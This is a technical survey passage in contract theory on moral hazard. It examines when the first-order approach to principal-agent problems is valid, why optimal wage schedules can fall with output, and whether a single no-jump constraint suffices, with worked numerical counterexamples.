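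Without MLRP, the claim about v′ fails. Wherever the wage falls with output, v′ is negative, so a convex F, which was supposed to guarantee concavity, pushes U″ up instead of down. Whether the agent's utility stays concave depends on the size of this effect relative to the opposite effect where the wage rises, and on how convex the effort cost is.

Even a small violation of the monotone likelihood ratio property can be enough to make the first-order approach fail. Suppose output is 1, 2 or 3 and effort, a, can be anything from 0 to 2. The probabilities of the three outputs are 0.9 − 0.4a, 0.05 + 0.2a + 0.05a² and 0.05 + 0.2a − 0.05a². More effort makes output more likely to be at least 2 and more likely to be 3, and the probabilities that output is at most 1 and at most 2 are both convex in effort (the first is linear). The agent has square-root utility, an effort cost of 1.34a and a reservation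 utility of 0.66, and the principal wants an effort of 1.

| Output | Probability, effort 0 | Probability, effort 1 | Probability, effort 2 | Score at effort 1 | Utility from pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 3 |

The last column gives the solution to the relaxed problem. MLRP fails only because the score drops between outputs 2 and 3, yet the agent's expected utility under this contract is 0.66 + 0.05(a − 1)². The intended effort of 1 therefore minimizes the agent's expected utility, and the agent prefers either extreme. To induce an effort of 1, the principal must pay at least as much for output 3 as for output 2. The cheapest contract that induces this effort gives the agent a utility of 0.325 for output 1 and 3.675 for output 2 or 3. Its expected cost is 6.81, compared with 6.68 in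 the relaxed problem.

Even with MLRP, the convexity condition is demanding. For years the literature had only one nontrivial distribution that satisfied both conditions, F(y|a) = yᵃ for outputs between 0 and 1. LiCalzi and Spaeter (2003), in *Distributions for the first-order approach to principal-agent problems*, added two large families. One member is

F(y|a) = y + (y − y²)/(a + 1),

again for outputs between 0 and 1. Some of their densities have a single peak, and some are high at both ends and low in the middle. The conditions are thus compatible with many shapes, but most of the distributions in statistics textbooks do not satisfy them.

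### Why additive noise fails the convexity condition

Under additive noise, F(y|a) = H(y − a), where H is the distribution function of the noise and h its density. Differentiating once with respect to a gives −h(y − a), and differentiating again gives

F_aa(y|a) = h′(y − a).

Convexity in effort therefore requires a noise density that never falls. Every single-peaked density with a falling side violates this, whether or not it is log-concave, including the normal, logistic, Laplace, Student-t and Cauchy. No density spread over the whole line can satisfy the condition, because the area under a curve that never falls would be infinite. The noise would need a highest possible value, and the highest possible output would then move with effort, contrary to the assumption of a fixed range.

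Consider a contract that pays a bonus when output exceeds 3, where output is effort plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Raising effort from 0 to 1 raises the chance of a bonus from 0.1 to 2.3 percent. A second unit of effort raises it to 16 percent, and a third to 50 percent. Because returns to effort increase until effort reaches the threshold, a little effort may be worth less to the agent than either none or a lot.

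So MLRP alone does not validate the first-order approach. Normal noise satisfies MLRP, but Rogerson's result does not cover it. The approach may still give the right answer in that case, because Rogerson's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The next justification is much better suited to additive noise.

### Jewitt's conditions

Jewitt (1988), in *Justifying the First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, asked less of the distribution and more of the contract. If the agent's utility from pay rises with output at a diminishing rate, the distribution function need not be convex in effort at every output. It is enough that its running total is convex. Write

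K(y|a) = ∫ F_aa(t|a) dt, taken over all outputs t up to y,

and require K to be zero or positive for every y. A second integration by parts turns the integral in U″ into

∫ v′(y) F_aa(y|a) dy = v′(ȳ) K(ȳ|a) − ∫ v″(y) K(y|a) dy.

With v′ ≥ 0, v″ ≤ 0 and K ≥ 0, both parts of the right side help, and U is concave.

The principal's problem determines the contract, so Jewitt had to find assumptions that make v rising and concave. By the wage formula, v(y) = ω(λ + μ s(y)), where ω converts a value of 1/u′(w) into the utility of the corresponding wage. The function ω is always increasing for a risk-averse agent. If it is also concave, and the score is rising and concave in output, then v is rising and concave. Jewitt's result needs both properties of the score because a rising score that is convex somewhere can make v convex there, and a falling score makes v fall.

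The requirement on ω concerns only the agent's risk preferences. Kirkegaard (2017), in *A unifying approach to incentive compatibility in moral hazard problems*, checks this requirement for common utility functions. For logarithmic utility, ω is a logarithm, which is concave. For utility proportional to a power β of the wage, with β positive, ω is concave only if β is at most 1/2, and it is linear when β equals 1/2 (square-root utility).

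In Holmstrom's machine repairman example, output y is the time until the next breakdown, which is exponentially distributed with mean equal to effort a. Jewitt's conditions can justify the first-order approach here, although the distribution function fails Rogerson's convexity condition at every output above 2a. The second derivative with respect to a of the integral of the distribution function up to y is K(y|a) = y² exp(−y/a)/a³, which is never negative, and the score is linear in y. The first-order approach is therefore valid with logarithmic utility and a reservation utility high enough to keep all wages positive.

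For additive noise, the condition on the distribution always holds. Since F_aa = h′(y − a), its running total is K(y|a) = h(y − a), and a density is never negative. More directly, output is a + e, so the agent's expected utility is the average of v(a + e) over the noise e, minus c(a). If v is concave, each v(a + e) is concave in a, and so is their average. It remains to check whether the contract makes v concave.

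Normal noise has a linear score, which seems to meet Jewitt's conditions, but the score falls without limit as output falls. At low enough outputs, the right side of the wage formula is negative and no wage can satisfy it. The principal therefore needs a wage floor, and Jung and colleagues object that the floor destroys the concavity on which Jewitt's argument relies. With a floor, utility from pay is flat up to some output and then starts to rise, which creates a convex kink. The objection applies to any additive noise spread over the whole line, because a function that is rising and concave everywhere on the line must fall without limit to the left, and a floor prevents this. Logistic and Laplace noise have bounded scores, but those scores are not concave.

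The kink can make the first-order approach fail. Take normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, square-root utility, an effort cost of a²/2, a reservation utility of zero and an intended action of 3. The solution of the relaxed problem pays nothing for outputs below about 1.69 and gives the agent about 3.31 in utility for each unit of output above that. At the intended action, expected utility from pay is 4.5, which equals the effort cost, and the agent's expected utility has a local maximum of zero. But an agent who makes very little effort has almost no effort cost, never receives a negative wage and occasionally gets a positive one by luck. His best choice is an effort of about 0.25, which gives him an expected utility of about 0.08. The approach fails here even though MLRP holds. A higher reservation utility makes the wage floor bind less often, which can restore the approach.

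The score of Student-t noise falls in both tails and is not concave, so it meets neither requirement. Rogerson's proof fails because v′ changes sign, and Jewitt's fails because both v′ and v″ do. The first-order approach may still be valid in a particular case. Under the Cauchy contract that induced an action of 1, the wage fell over much of the range, but the agent's utility was still concave in effort because the convexity of the effort cost outweighed the convexity that came from the contract. At an intended action of 3, with stronger incentives, the same cost function was no longer convex enough to keep utility concave.

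### Later conditions and their use of the monotone likelihood ratio property

Kirkegaard brought Rogerson's and Jewitt's arguments together by turning the incentive problem into a choice between lotteries. Replace the distribution function with its straight-line approximation at the intended action a₀:

Fᴸ(y|a) = F(y|a₀) + (a − a₀) F_a(y|a₀).

The imaginary problem also uses a straight-line approximation of the effort cost at a₀. If the contract makes the agent's utility flat at a₀, every action in this problem gives the agent the same expected utility. Because a convex cost is never below its straight-line approximation, the agent has no profitable deviation if, at each action, the imaginary lottery over outputs is at least as attractive as the real one.

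If F is convex in effort, as in Rogerson's case, it lies above its tangent line, so the imaginary lottery gives the agent a better chance of exceeding any given output than F does. Everyone whose utility rises with output therefore prefers the lottery, which is first-order stochastic dominance. Under Jewitt's weaker condition, everyone whose utility is both rising and concave prefers it, which is second-order stochastic dominance. Kirkegaard extended the sequence to higher orders, each of which requires more structure in the contract and less in the distribution.

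An earlier version, *Local Incentive Compatibility in Moral Hazard Problems* (Kirkegaard, 2013), shows that the original conditions cannot be weakened. Rogerson's convexity condition is the weakest that guarantees the result at every action when v is known only to be increasing, and Jewitt's is the weakest when v is also known to be concave. Without MLRP, v may rise in some places and fall in others. By the same reasoning, the guarantee then requires F_aa to be zero everywhere, unless the effort cost helps. Each probability must therefore be linear in effort, which is a very special technology but a useful one because it puts no restriction on the shape of the contract.

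*Two New Conditions Supporting the First‐Order Approach to Multisignal Principal–Agent Problems* (Conlon, 2009) extends both classic results to principals who observe several signals. Its version of Rogerson's result requires that effort have diminishing returns in raising the probability of any set of outcomes that includes every outcome better than one of its members. This condition is harder to satisfy with more signals, and it must fail with enough independent and identically distributed ones. Kirkegaard's version for independent signals avoids this problem but needs stronger assumptions about the agent's utility. Conlon and Kirkegaard both assume that higher values of each signal are better evidence of effort, which is MLRP in several dimensions.

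Chade and Swinkels (2020), in *The no-upward-crossing condition, comparative statics, and the moral-hazard problem*, made Jewitt's conditions easier to check. Their condition compares an increase in effort from a low starting point with an increase from a high one. As the output threshold rises, the increase from the high starting point must matter relatively more for the chance of exceeding it. In their illustration, going from no exercise to an occasional stroll affects whether someone can cover one mile in half an hour, while going from regular walking to jogging affects whether that person can cover three. When effort makes higher outputs more likely, the condition is that F_aa/F_a never falls as output rises. Given this, MLRP and Jewitt's assumptions about the score and ω, the first-order approach is valid if expected output is less convex in effort than the effort cost is:

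E[y|a]″ / E[y|a]′ < c″(a)/c′(a).

One inequality at each action replaces Jewitt's separate check of K at every output. Under additive noise, the left side of this inequality is zero, so any strictly convex cost satisfies it.

With additive noise, F_aa/F_a equals −h′(y − a)/h(y − a), which is the score. The no-upward-crossing condition is then equivalent to MLRP, so it does not help when MLRP fails. Chade and Swinkels find that their condition fails most naturally for mixtures, as when a student does not know whether a professor is a soft or a harsh grader. Mixtures of good and bad times violate MLRP in a similar way.

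Fagart and Fluet (2012), in *The First-Order Approach when the Cost of Effort is Money*, study agents who pay for effort in money, such as subcontractors, so that effort changes their attitude to risk. The paper also assumes MLRP. One of its results holds when a wage floor binds, but it requires the logarithm of the distribution function to be convex in effort, a stricter condition than Rogerson's.

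Jung and colleagues come closest to doing without MLRP. The intended action only has to maximize the agent's expected utility, so they do not try to make that utility concave. They look for a proxy, a second contract under which the intended action is known to be best, and show that the relaxed problem's contract gives the agent the same expected utility as the proxy at that action and less at every other. This method can cover normal noise with a binding wage floor. It ranks outcomes by their score at the intended action instead of by output, so a contract that falls with output is not in itself a problem.

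One alternative to MLRP is to assume that more effort always makes high scores more likely. The average score must then keep rising with effort, however far the agent is from the intended action a₀. This fails under Student-t noise because the score approaches zero in both tails, so the average score returns toward zero when effort is very far from a₀ in either direction. For Cauchy noise with a scale of 1, the average score is 2(a − a₀)/[4 + (a − a₀)²], which rises with effort only within two units of a₀.

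## In what sense is the general problem unsolved?

When the first-order approach fails, the principal's problem is still well defined, and a computer can often find the best contract for a given numerical example. Whether the problem counts as solved depends on whether one wants a formula for the wage, a theorem about the shape of the wage schedule, or an algorithm. A formula exists, but some of its terms are unknown until the problem is solved. An algorithm exists whenever the agent has finitely many actions. There are few theorems about the schedule's shape, and even the monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP) guarantees less than one might hope.

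### A formula with unknown terms

Suppose that the principal wants action a₀ and the agent could switch to any of the actions a₁, …, a_m. Balancing cost and benefit at each output, as in the two-action case, gives

1/u′(w(y)) = λ + Σ μ_j [1 − f(y|a_j)/f(y|a₀)]

wherever the wage is above its floor. Each μ_j is zero or positive, and it is zero if the agent strictly prefers a₀ to a_j. The formula assumes nothing about the shape of the noise and does not rely on the first-order approach.

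For a deviation close to a₀, the term becomes the μ s(y) of the earlier, shorter formula, so the first-order approach assumes that only deviations close to a₀ have positive multipliers. If this is correct, only λ and μ remain to be found. Textbooks and surveys therefore attach a condition to the shorter formula. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), for example, gives it only for cases where the first-order approach applies, and cites MLRP and Rogerson's convexity condition as the justification.

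With a continuous range of actions, the sum can become an integral over all possible deviations. Ke and Ryan mention an earlier result of theirs for problems without MLRP, which involves infinitely many multipliers. Such a formula gives the form of the optimal contract, but calculating a wage from it requires first knowing which deviations matter and how much.

### An algorithm for finitely many actions

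With finitely many actions and outputs, Grossman and Hart's change of variable makes it possible to compute an optimal contract. When the principal chooses utilities instead of wages, inducing a given action means minimizing a convex cost under finitely many linear constraints, whatever the shape of the output probabilities. A standard solver either finds the global minimum or shows that no contract induces the action, and the principal can then compare profits across actions.

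This approach can still work when output is continuous. If the agent has finitely many actions, the formula has one multiplier for participation and one for each alternative action. The principal can search over this short list of multipliers even if the contract has to specify a wage for every output level in a continuous range.

The problem is harder when the agent chooses from a continuum of actions. If there are n possible outputs, the contract consists of n wages, and under mild conditions at most n constraints (counting the wage floors) need positive multipliers at the optimum. A small set of constraints would therefore be enough, but this result does not identify which ones. If output is also continuous, the set may be infinite. A fine grid of actions gives an approximate answer for one set of parameter values, but it does not show how the contract depends on the noise, the cost of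 effort or the agent's attitude to risk.

### Which constraints bind?

No known rule identifies, before the problem is solved, which deviations will have positive multipliers. Mirrlees proposed keeping the agent's first-order condition and adding no-jump constraints. Under any smooth contract, the agent's best alternative to a₀ is either an action at which his expected utility is flat or an endpoint of the range of effort, so it is enough to compare a₀ with those actions.

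The flat points move when the contract changes, so the principal would have to know them for every contract under consideration. Ke and Ryan note that no general procedure for listing them is known. The problem is circular because the choice of contract depends on which deviations tempt the agent, and those depend on the contract.

Work from 2026 has not removed the circularity. Bai and colleagues derive conditions that an optimal contract must satisfy when outputs are finite and the agent's utility is not concave in effort. Their conditions can hold even if other actions tie with the chosen one, as long as some change in the contract would favor the chosen action over all the others and leave the principal's payoff unchanged to first order. But checking this requires a candidate optimum and the list of actions that tie with the chosen one. In the September 2026 version of their paper, Azevedo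 and Wolff find the binding deviations by numerical search.

The gap also affects what the principal should measure. Holmstrom's informativeness principle holds that an extra signal is worth using in the contract if and only if it provides information about the action that output does not. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* shows that the principle may not apply when that approach is invalid. The long formula suggests why, since it includes only the likelihood ratios for binding deviations. A signal that helps distinguish a₀ from slightly lower effort therefore has no value if the only binding deviation is to a distant action that the signal cannot distinguish from a₀.

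### One more action

The earlier three-output example shows how much a contract can depend on a single constraint. High effort costs the agent 1 and gives the three outputs probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Low effort costs nothing and gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. With only these two actions, the wages that induce high effort are 0.25, 9 and 0.25.

Suppose the agent can also take a shortcut, which produces the three outputs with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 and has a disutility of k. If the outputs are worth 0, 100 and 110 to the principal, expected output is worth 82 under high effort, 71 under the shortcut and 64 under low effort. Under the old contract, the agent's utility is 1 from high effort and 2 − k from the shortcut. If k is at least 1, the agent still chooses high effort. If k is 0.95, the agent takes the shortcut, and the principal's expected profit falls from 76.5 to 65.5.

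Compared with high effort, the shortcut moves a probability of 0.1 from output 3 to output 1 and saves the agent 1 − k. To deter it, the contract must satisfy

v₃ − v₁ ≥ 10(1 − k).

The table shows the cheapest contract that induces high effort at several values of k.

| Cost of the shortcut, k | Wages for outputs 1, 2, 3 | Expected wage | Profit from high effort | Most profitable action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
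| 1 or more | 0.25, 9, 0.25 | 5.5 | 76.5 | High effort |
| 0.95 | 0.0625, 9, 0.5625 | 5.525 | 76.475 | High effort |
| 0.7 | 0, 16, 9 | 11.4 | 70.6 | High effort |
| 0.5 | 0, 25, 25 | 20 | 62 | Shortcut |
| 0.4 | 0, 30.25, 36 | 25.35 | 56.65 | Shortcut |

At k = 0.95, the change is small. Outputs 1 and 3 no longer pay the same, because output 3 is better evidence against the shortcut. The wages satisfy the formula with λ = 4 and a multiplier of 3 on low effort, both unchanged, and a multiplier of 1 on the shortcut.

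When k falls below 0.9, the wage for output 1 is at its floor, so the principal can deter the shortcut only by paying more for output 3. But low effort produces output 3 twice as often as high effort does, so the principal must also pay more for output 2 to keep low effort unattractive. The agent then gets more than the reservation utility.

At k = 0.5, all three actions give the agent a utility of 3, and inducing high effort costs 20. The principal would earn more by paying a flat wage of 1 and accepting low effort, which yields a profit of 63. The best choice is to induce the shortcut with wages of about 1.85, 3.16 and 0.06, which yields 68.5. The optimal action switches from high effort to the shortcut at a k of about 0.63.

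The shape of the high-effort contract changes as well. At k = 0.7, it still pays most for the middle output, but at k = 0.4, pay rises with output throughout. With two actions, the likelihood ratio between high and low effort alone determined the shape. The probabilities under those two actions, and therefore their likelihood ratio, are the same in every row, so the principal could not have predicted these changes from the two-action problem.

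*Initiative* (2025) finds a similar effect in a more realistic setting. The agent chooses effort and can also take initiative, which makes low outputs more likely. A low output therefore suggests low effort but also initiative, so the principal punishes it less harshly. A high output suggests both effort and initiative, and the principal rewards it generously. The paper suggests that this may help explain why chief executives' options and tenured academics' pay vary more with the degree of success than with the degree of failure. If the safe project is attractive enough, the best contract may not be monotone.

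### Relabelling outputs

With two actions, the failure of MLRP does not explain these difficulties, because sorting the outputs by their likelihood ratio always restores the property. Azevedo and Wolff point out that the cost-minimization problem is the same after any one-to-one relabelling of outputs that does not depend on the action.

In the two-action version of the example, outputs 1 and 3 have the same likelihood ratio, so they can be relabeled as a single result. There is then one good result (output 2) and one bad result (anything else), and the wage schedule no longer has a hump. The same relabeling works for two-action problems with Cauchy or two-humped noise.

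The principal still needs the original output values to decide which action to induce. Outputs 1 and 3 are equally good evidence of high rather than low effort, but one is worth 0 and the other 110. Relabelling therefore simplifies the first step of the Grossman and Hart procedure but does not change the second.

With three or more actions, a single order of outputs may not work for every comparison between actions. In the example, output 2 is the best evidence for high effort over low effort. Output 3 is the best evidence for high effort over the shortcut, and output 2 is neutral in that comparison. Output 2 would therefore have to rank at the top for the comparison with low effort and in the middle for the comparison with the shortcut, which no single order allows.

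Cauchy noise has the same problem over a continuous range of actions. Suppose that the scale is 1 and the principal wants an effort of 3. For a deviation to effort 3 − D, the output that is the strongest evidence of the intended action is

3 − D/2 + √(1 + D²/4).

The output that best distinguishes an effort of 3 from a lower effort is close to 4 if the deviation is very small, about 3.41 if the agent falls short by two units, and about 3.30 if the agent does nothing. The ranking of two outputs can therefore depend on the deviation. An output of 4 has a score of 1 and an output of 3.3 has a score of 0.55, so 4 is better evidence against slightly lower effort. But an output of 3.3 is 10.9 times as likely under an effort of 3 as under no effort, while an output of 4 is only 8.5 times as likely. If the constraints against small deviations and against zero effort both bind, the wage peaks somewhere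 between 3.30 and 4, depending on the multipliers.

A single ordering of outputs works for some large families of actions. If every action produces a mixture of the same two distributions and more effort puts more weight on the better one, then sorting outputs by the likelihood ratio of those two distributions makes the likelihood ratio between any two actions monotone. So the problem is hard when there are several relevant deviations whose likelihood ratios rank the outputs differently. Densities with two humps or heavy tails often cause this, but not if the agent has only two actions.

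### The shape of pay when the property holds

Even if a single ordering of outputs makes the likelihood ratio monotone for every pair of actions, the wage may fall as output rises. This can happen when the constraint that stops the agent from switching to a higher action binds, because it adds a term to the wage formula that decreases with output. Grossman and Hart gave an example in 1983 with three outputs and three actions. The agent's utility from pay is the cube root of three times the wage, and the reservation utility is about 0.464. The table gives the cheapest contract that induces the middle action.

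| Output | Probability, low action (cost 0) | Probability, middle action (cost 0.449) | Probability, high action (cost 0.772) | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.943 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.772 |

The likelihood ratios satisfy MLRP, yet the wage is lower for output 3 than for output 2. The agent is indifferent among all three actions, so the principal has to deter too much work as well as too little. Output 3 is twice as likely under the high action as under the middle one, so it is evidence of overwork. With this utility function, the left side of the formula is the square of the agent's utility from pay. The multiplier λ is 1.25, and the multipliers for the low and high actions are 2 and 1. The right side is therefore 1.25 + 2(0.25) + 1(0.25) = 2 at output 2, and 1.25 + 2(0.75) + 1(−1) = 1.75 at output 3.

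Grossman and Hart also said that one could choose values for the outputs that would make the middle action the principal's best choice. Monahan and Vemuri (1987), in *Monotonicity of Second-Best Optimal Contracts*, showed that this is impossible. The cheapest contracts cost about 0.033 for the low action, 0.571 for the middle one and 0.743 for the high one. Let d₁ be the extra value of output 2 over output 1, and d₂ the extra value of output 3 over output 2, neither of them negative. Moving from the low to the middle action raises expected value by

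d₁/3 + d₂/4,

and moving from the middle to the high action raises it by

d₁/4 + d₂/3.

The principal's gain from moving the agent from the low action to the middle one is at most 4/3 of the gain from moving the agent from the middle action to the high one. The middle action costs 0.538 more than the low one, so it beats the low action only if the first gain is at least 0.538. The second gain is then at least 0.40, which exceeds the extra 0.172 that the high action costs. The principal therefore always prefers either the low action or the high one to the middle one, and under the cheapest contracts for those two actions, pay does not fall as output rises.

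Monahan and Vemuri then proved that with three outputs and any finite number of actions, MLRP is enough to ensure that the principal chooses a nondecreasing contract. If the cheapest contract for some action falls anywhere, the agent must be indifferent between that action and a more costly one. The same contract therefore also induces the more costly action, which limits how much more the principal would have to pay for it. They used this limit to show that the principal would never choose the action in between. For more than three outputs, they only conjectured the same result.

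The conjecture fails with four outputs. Suppose that the agent has square-root utility and a reservation utility of 14.3.

| Output | Value to principal | Probability, low action (cost 0) | Probability, middle action (cost 0.7) | Probability, high action (cost 1.1) | Wage for middle action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 174 |
| 2 | 312 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 231 |
| 3 | 313 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 216 |
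| 4 | 314 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 279 |

All the likelihood ratios are nondecreasing in output. The cheapest contract for the middle action gives the agent utilities from pay of 13.2, 15.2, 14.7 and 16.7 at outputs 1 to 4. These satisfy the formula with λ = 30 and multipliers of 6 on the low action and 1.2 on the high one. The contract's expected cost is 226.9, and the principal's profit is 52.2. The cheapest contracts for the low and high actions would yield profits of 51.8 and 52.0, so the principal chooses the middle action and pays less for output 3 than for output 2.

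Three outputs are too few for this. Here, nearly all the value comes from avoiding output 1. The middle action avoids it much more often than the low action does, and the high action avoids it only slightly more often than the middle one. Pay dips at a higher output, which deters the agent from taking the high action. So Grossman and Hart were right that MLRP does not guarantee a nondecreasing contract, even though their example does not show this for the action the principal would choose.

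Ke and Ryan call the Grossman and Hart example a troubling counterexample, and cite Monahan and Vemuri's *Monotone second-best optimal contracts* (1996) as a further analysis of it. Ke and Ryan's description is fair for the problem they study, where the action is given. They attribute the falling wage to the inflexibility of contracts with only a few possible outputs. They argue that with a continuous range of outputs, MLRP and some technical assumptions guarantee a nondecreasing contract for a given action, even if the first-order approach fails.

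The four-output example casts doubt on that result as well. We can spread each output over its own interval, smooth the joins between the densities, and let the agent also choose any mixture of the middle distribution with one of the other two, at a cost mixed in the same proportions. If the agent cannot gain from either extreme action, he cannot gain from a mixture, so the extra actions do not change the cheapest contract for the middle action, which still pays less for some higher outputs than for lower ones. This version appears to meet all the assumptions that Ke and Ryan list, so their theorem probably needs another assumption, perhaps one that prevents upward and downward deviations from binding at the same time.

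## Can one extra constraint replace the missing ones?

One extra constraint is enough in some problems, and there is a simple test of whether it has worked. Ke and Ryan's solution method rests on a stronger claim, a theorem that a single well-chosen no-jump constraint can replace all the incentive constraints under the monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP) and some technical conditions. Ke (2012) had made a similar claim without MLRP in *A Max-min-max Approach for General Moral Hazard Problem*. Both claims are too strong, but the method is still useful.

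### Mirrlees's repair

Mirrlees's repair adds no-jump constraints to the first-order condition. It can solve Ke and Ryan's earlier example, in which the contract is a single number z. The agent gets −za − (a² − 1)², the principal gets za − 2a², and the reservation utility is −2. The first-order approach gives the false solutions (z, a) = (3/2, 1/2) and (−3/2, −1/2) for this example.

We now also require that the agent like a at least as much as −1 and 1. For an action strictly between −1 and 1, the first-order condition z = 4a(1 − a²) and the comparison with −1 together require a ≤ −1/3. The first-order condition and the comparison with 1 require a ≥ 1/3. No action satisfies both, so only actions of at least 1 or at most −1 remain. Among these actions, the principal's payoff, 2a² − 4a⁴, is highest at a = 1 and a = −1, where z = 0. The true solutions are therefore (0, 1) and (0, −1).

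The comparisons with −1 and 1 work because these are the agent's two best responses to the optimal contract. Someone who did not know the answer would have no reason to pick them. A partial list is not enough, since the comparison with −1 alone does not rule out the false solution (−3/2, −1/2).

The number of conditions also grows quickly. Ke counts (r + 1)(N + 1) of them when the agent has r alternative best responses and divides effort among N tasks. They are a first-order condition for each task at each best response, r no-jump constraints and the participation constraint.

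Araujo and Moreira (2001), in *A general Lagrangian approach for non-concave moral hazard problems*, shortened the list of constraints for a single task. If the agent is indifferent between the intended action and an alternative, and no other action is better, then his utility is already flat at the alternative. They therefore dropped the first-order conditions at the alternatives and added a second-order condition, that the agent's utility must not curve upward at the intended action.

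In one of their examples, the second-order condition rules out every effort except the endpoints. Output is worth 1 or 5, effort a lies between 0 and 0.9 and costs a², and the chance of the better output is a³. The agent has square-root utility and a reservation utility of zero. Let d be the extra utility he gets from pay when output is good. His first-order condition at a positive effort is 3a²d = 2a, and wherever it holds, the second derivative of his utility is 6ad − 2 = 2, so every flat point inside the range is a minimum. To induce an effort of 0.9, the principal only has to make it as attractive as zero effort, by paying about 1.23 for the better output and nothing for the worse one. Expected profit is then about 3.02, compared with 1 from no effort.

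One no-jump constraint is enough here because there are only two outputs. Incentives then depend only on the number d, so the deviation that requires the largest d determines the contract. With more outputs, deterring one deviation may require a differently shaped contract from deterring another. Second-order information helps less in that case because it is only local, and Araujo and Moreira still need to know the agent's other best responses.

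### Choosing the contract last

Ke and Ryan turn the search for the right constraint into an optimization problem. The incentive constraints say that the smallest value of U(w, a) − U(w, â), over all alternatives â, is not negative. Imagine, then, that the principal chooses an action a and a contract w, and an opponent chooses â afterwards. The principal gets the usual expected payoff if the agent likes a at least as much as â and gets a utility of at least b, and minus infinity otherwise. The order of choices is

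max over a, max over w, min over â.

The opponent will find any deviation that the contract fails to deter, so when b equals the reservation utility, this is the original problem. Ke and Ryan then swap the last two choices:

max over a, min over â, max over w.

They call this the sandwich problem because the minimum lies between two maxima. The principal now sees â before writing the contract and has to deter only that deviation, so the swap gives a relaxation whose value is at least as high as the true one. For a fixed action and a risk-neutral principal, solving it means finding the cheapest contract that deters each deviation on its own and taking the highest of these costs. Deterring all the deviations together costs at least that much and may cost more.

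When the contract has to deter only one deviation, â, the wage follows the earlier two-action formula, with one no-jump term for â. Ke and Ryan show that the contract and both multipliers are unique, and that they change smoothly with a and â as long as the two actions differ, so calculus can be used to find the worst alternative. Sometimes the worst â keeps moving closer to a without reaching it. In the limit, the no-jump constraint becomes the first-order condition, and the method gives the same contract as the first-order approach for that action.

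The bound b matters when the wage floor binds. The agent may then get more than the reservation utility at the true optimum, and a contract that promises only that much may be too cheap to deter every deviation. The right b is the agent's utility at the true optimum. Since nobody knows this in advance, Ke and Ryan start from the reservation utility and raise b until the principal's predicted payoff equals the payoff when the agent responds freely to the contract. They admit this search can be difficult. The search is unnecessary if the optimal wage stays strictly above the floor, because the participation constraint then binds.

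In the one-number example, whether the method works depends on b. With b = −2, the method gives a = 0 and z ≈ −1.09, with a predicted payoff of zero, but the agent would choose about 1.12 and the principal would get −3.7. The agent's utility is 0 at the true solutions, so we set b = 0 and consider only actions that are not negative, since the others are a mirror image. An action of 0 gives the agent −1, which is less than b. An action between 0 and 1 gives him at least 0 only if z is negative, but he then prefers an action of 1. For an action of 1 or more, the alternatives just below it are the hardest to deter, and deterring them requires z ≤ 4a − 4a³. The principal wants z as high as possible, so the payoff is again 2a² − 4a⁴, and the best choice is (0, 1).

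The swap is harmless here because the contract is a single number. At any positive action, a higher z helps the principal and hurts the agent, so a principal who must leave the agent a utility of b gains nothing by moving last. With many outputs, the principal can hold the agent's utility at b and still shift pay between outputs to suit each deviation.

### When one constraint is not enough

The method works well in another of Ke and Ryan's examples. Output is exponentially distributed with a mean equal to effort, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.5. Effort costs 1 − (a − 0.5)², utility from pay is 2√w, the reservation utility is zero and the lowest wage is 1/16. The cost of effort levels off at 0.5, so the first-order approach gives an effort of 0.5 and a flat wage of 0.25, but the agent would choose 0.1 at that wage. In the sandwich problem, the worst alternative is an effort of about 0.15. Deterring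 it requires a wage that rises from 0.12 when output is zero to nearly 0.32 when output is very high, at an expected cost of 0.254. Under this contract the agent can do no better than an effort of 0.5, so the contract is optimal.

When b is the reservation utility, the sandwich problem gives the principal at least as high a payoff as any feasible contract. If its solution induces the recommended action, no other contract can do better. This holds for any noise, log-concave or not.

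An example with exponential output shows that the contract may not pass, although Ke and Ryan state in their theorem that it always will when MLRP holds and b is right. Suppose mean output can be 0.2, 0.6 or 1, at effort costs of 0, 0.2 and 0.3. The agent has square-root utility and a reservation utility of 1, and the principal wants a mean of 1.

| Deviations deterred | Expected wage | Agent's gain from switching to 0.2 | Agent's gain from switching to 0.6 |
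|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 only | 1.7406 | 0 | 0.021 |
| 0.6 only | 1.7425 | 0.053 | 0 |
| Both | 1.7471 | 0 | 0 |

An agent who cuts mean output to 0.2 usually produces almost nothing, so the first contract concentrates its penalties on outputs near zero. Those penalties cover too narrow a range of outputs to deter a cut to 0.6. The second contract penalizes a wider range, but its penalties near zero are too mild to deter a cut to 0.2. The principal therefore needs both constraints.

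The example extends to the continuous range of actions that the theorem assumes. Effort can now take any value from 0.2 to 1, and its cost is the agent's expected utility from pay under the third contract, minus 1. This cost rises with effort and matches the three costs above. The third contract makes the agent indifferent among all actions, so it is still the cheapest way to induce an effort of 1. If each unit of output is worth 10, the principal wants an effort of 1, and the example meets all the theorem's assumptions. The most expensive single deviation to deter is an effort of about 0.38, which requires an expected wage of 1.7464. This predicted cost is wrong by less than 0.001, but an agent offered the contract designed to deter only that deviation would choose an effort of 0.2.

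A single constraint would be enough if the deviation could be a lottery over actions. In the third contract, the no-jump terms for actions 0.2 and 0.6 have weights of about 22 and 78 percent. The third contract is also the cheapest one that deters the agent from randomizing between those actions with those odds. The same is true whenever several no-jump terms appear in the wage formula, but finding the odds is as hard as finding the multipliers.

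### Where the proof uses the monotone likelihood ratio property

Much of Ke and Ryan's argument holds for any noise, including the sandwich bound, the uniqueness of the one-constraint contract and its limit as â approaches a. They use MLRP to argue that the cheapest contract for a given action has only one no-jump term. At each output y, they compare the marginal cost of giving the agent utility, 1/u′(w(y)), with the evidence against an alternative best response, 1 − f(y|â)/f(y|a). Under MLRP, the evidence moves in one direction as output rises. They argue that the marginal cost moves in the same direction, and that it must then be a straight-line function of the evidence, as the one-term formula requires.

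The second step does not follow, because two functions can rise together without being linearly related. In the exponential example, both functions rise with output, yet the optimal contract needs two terms.

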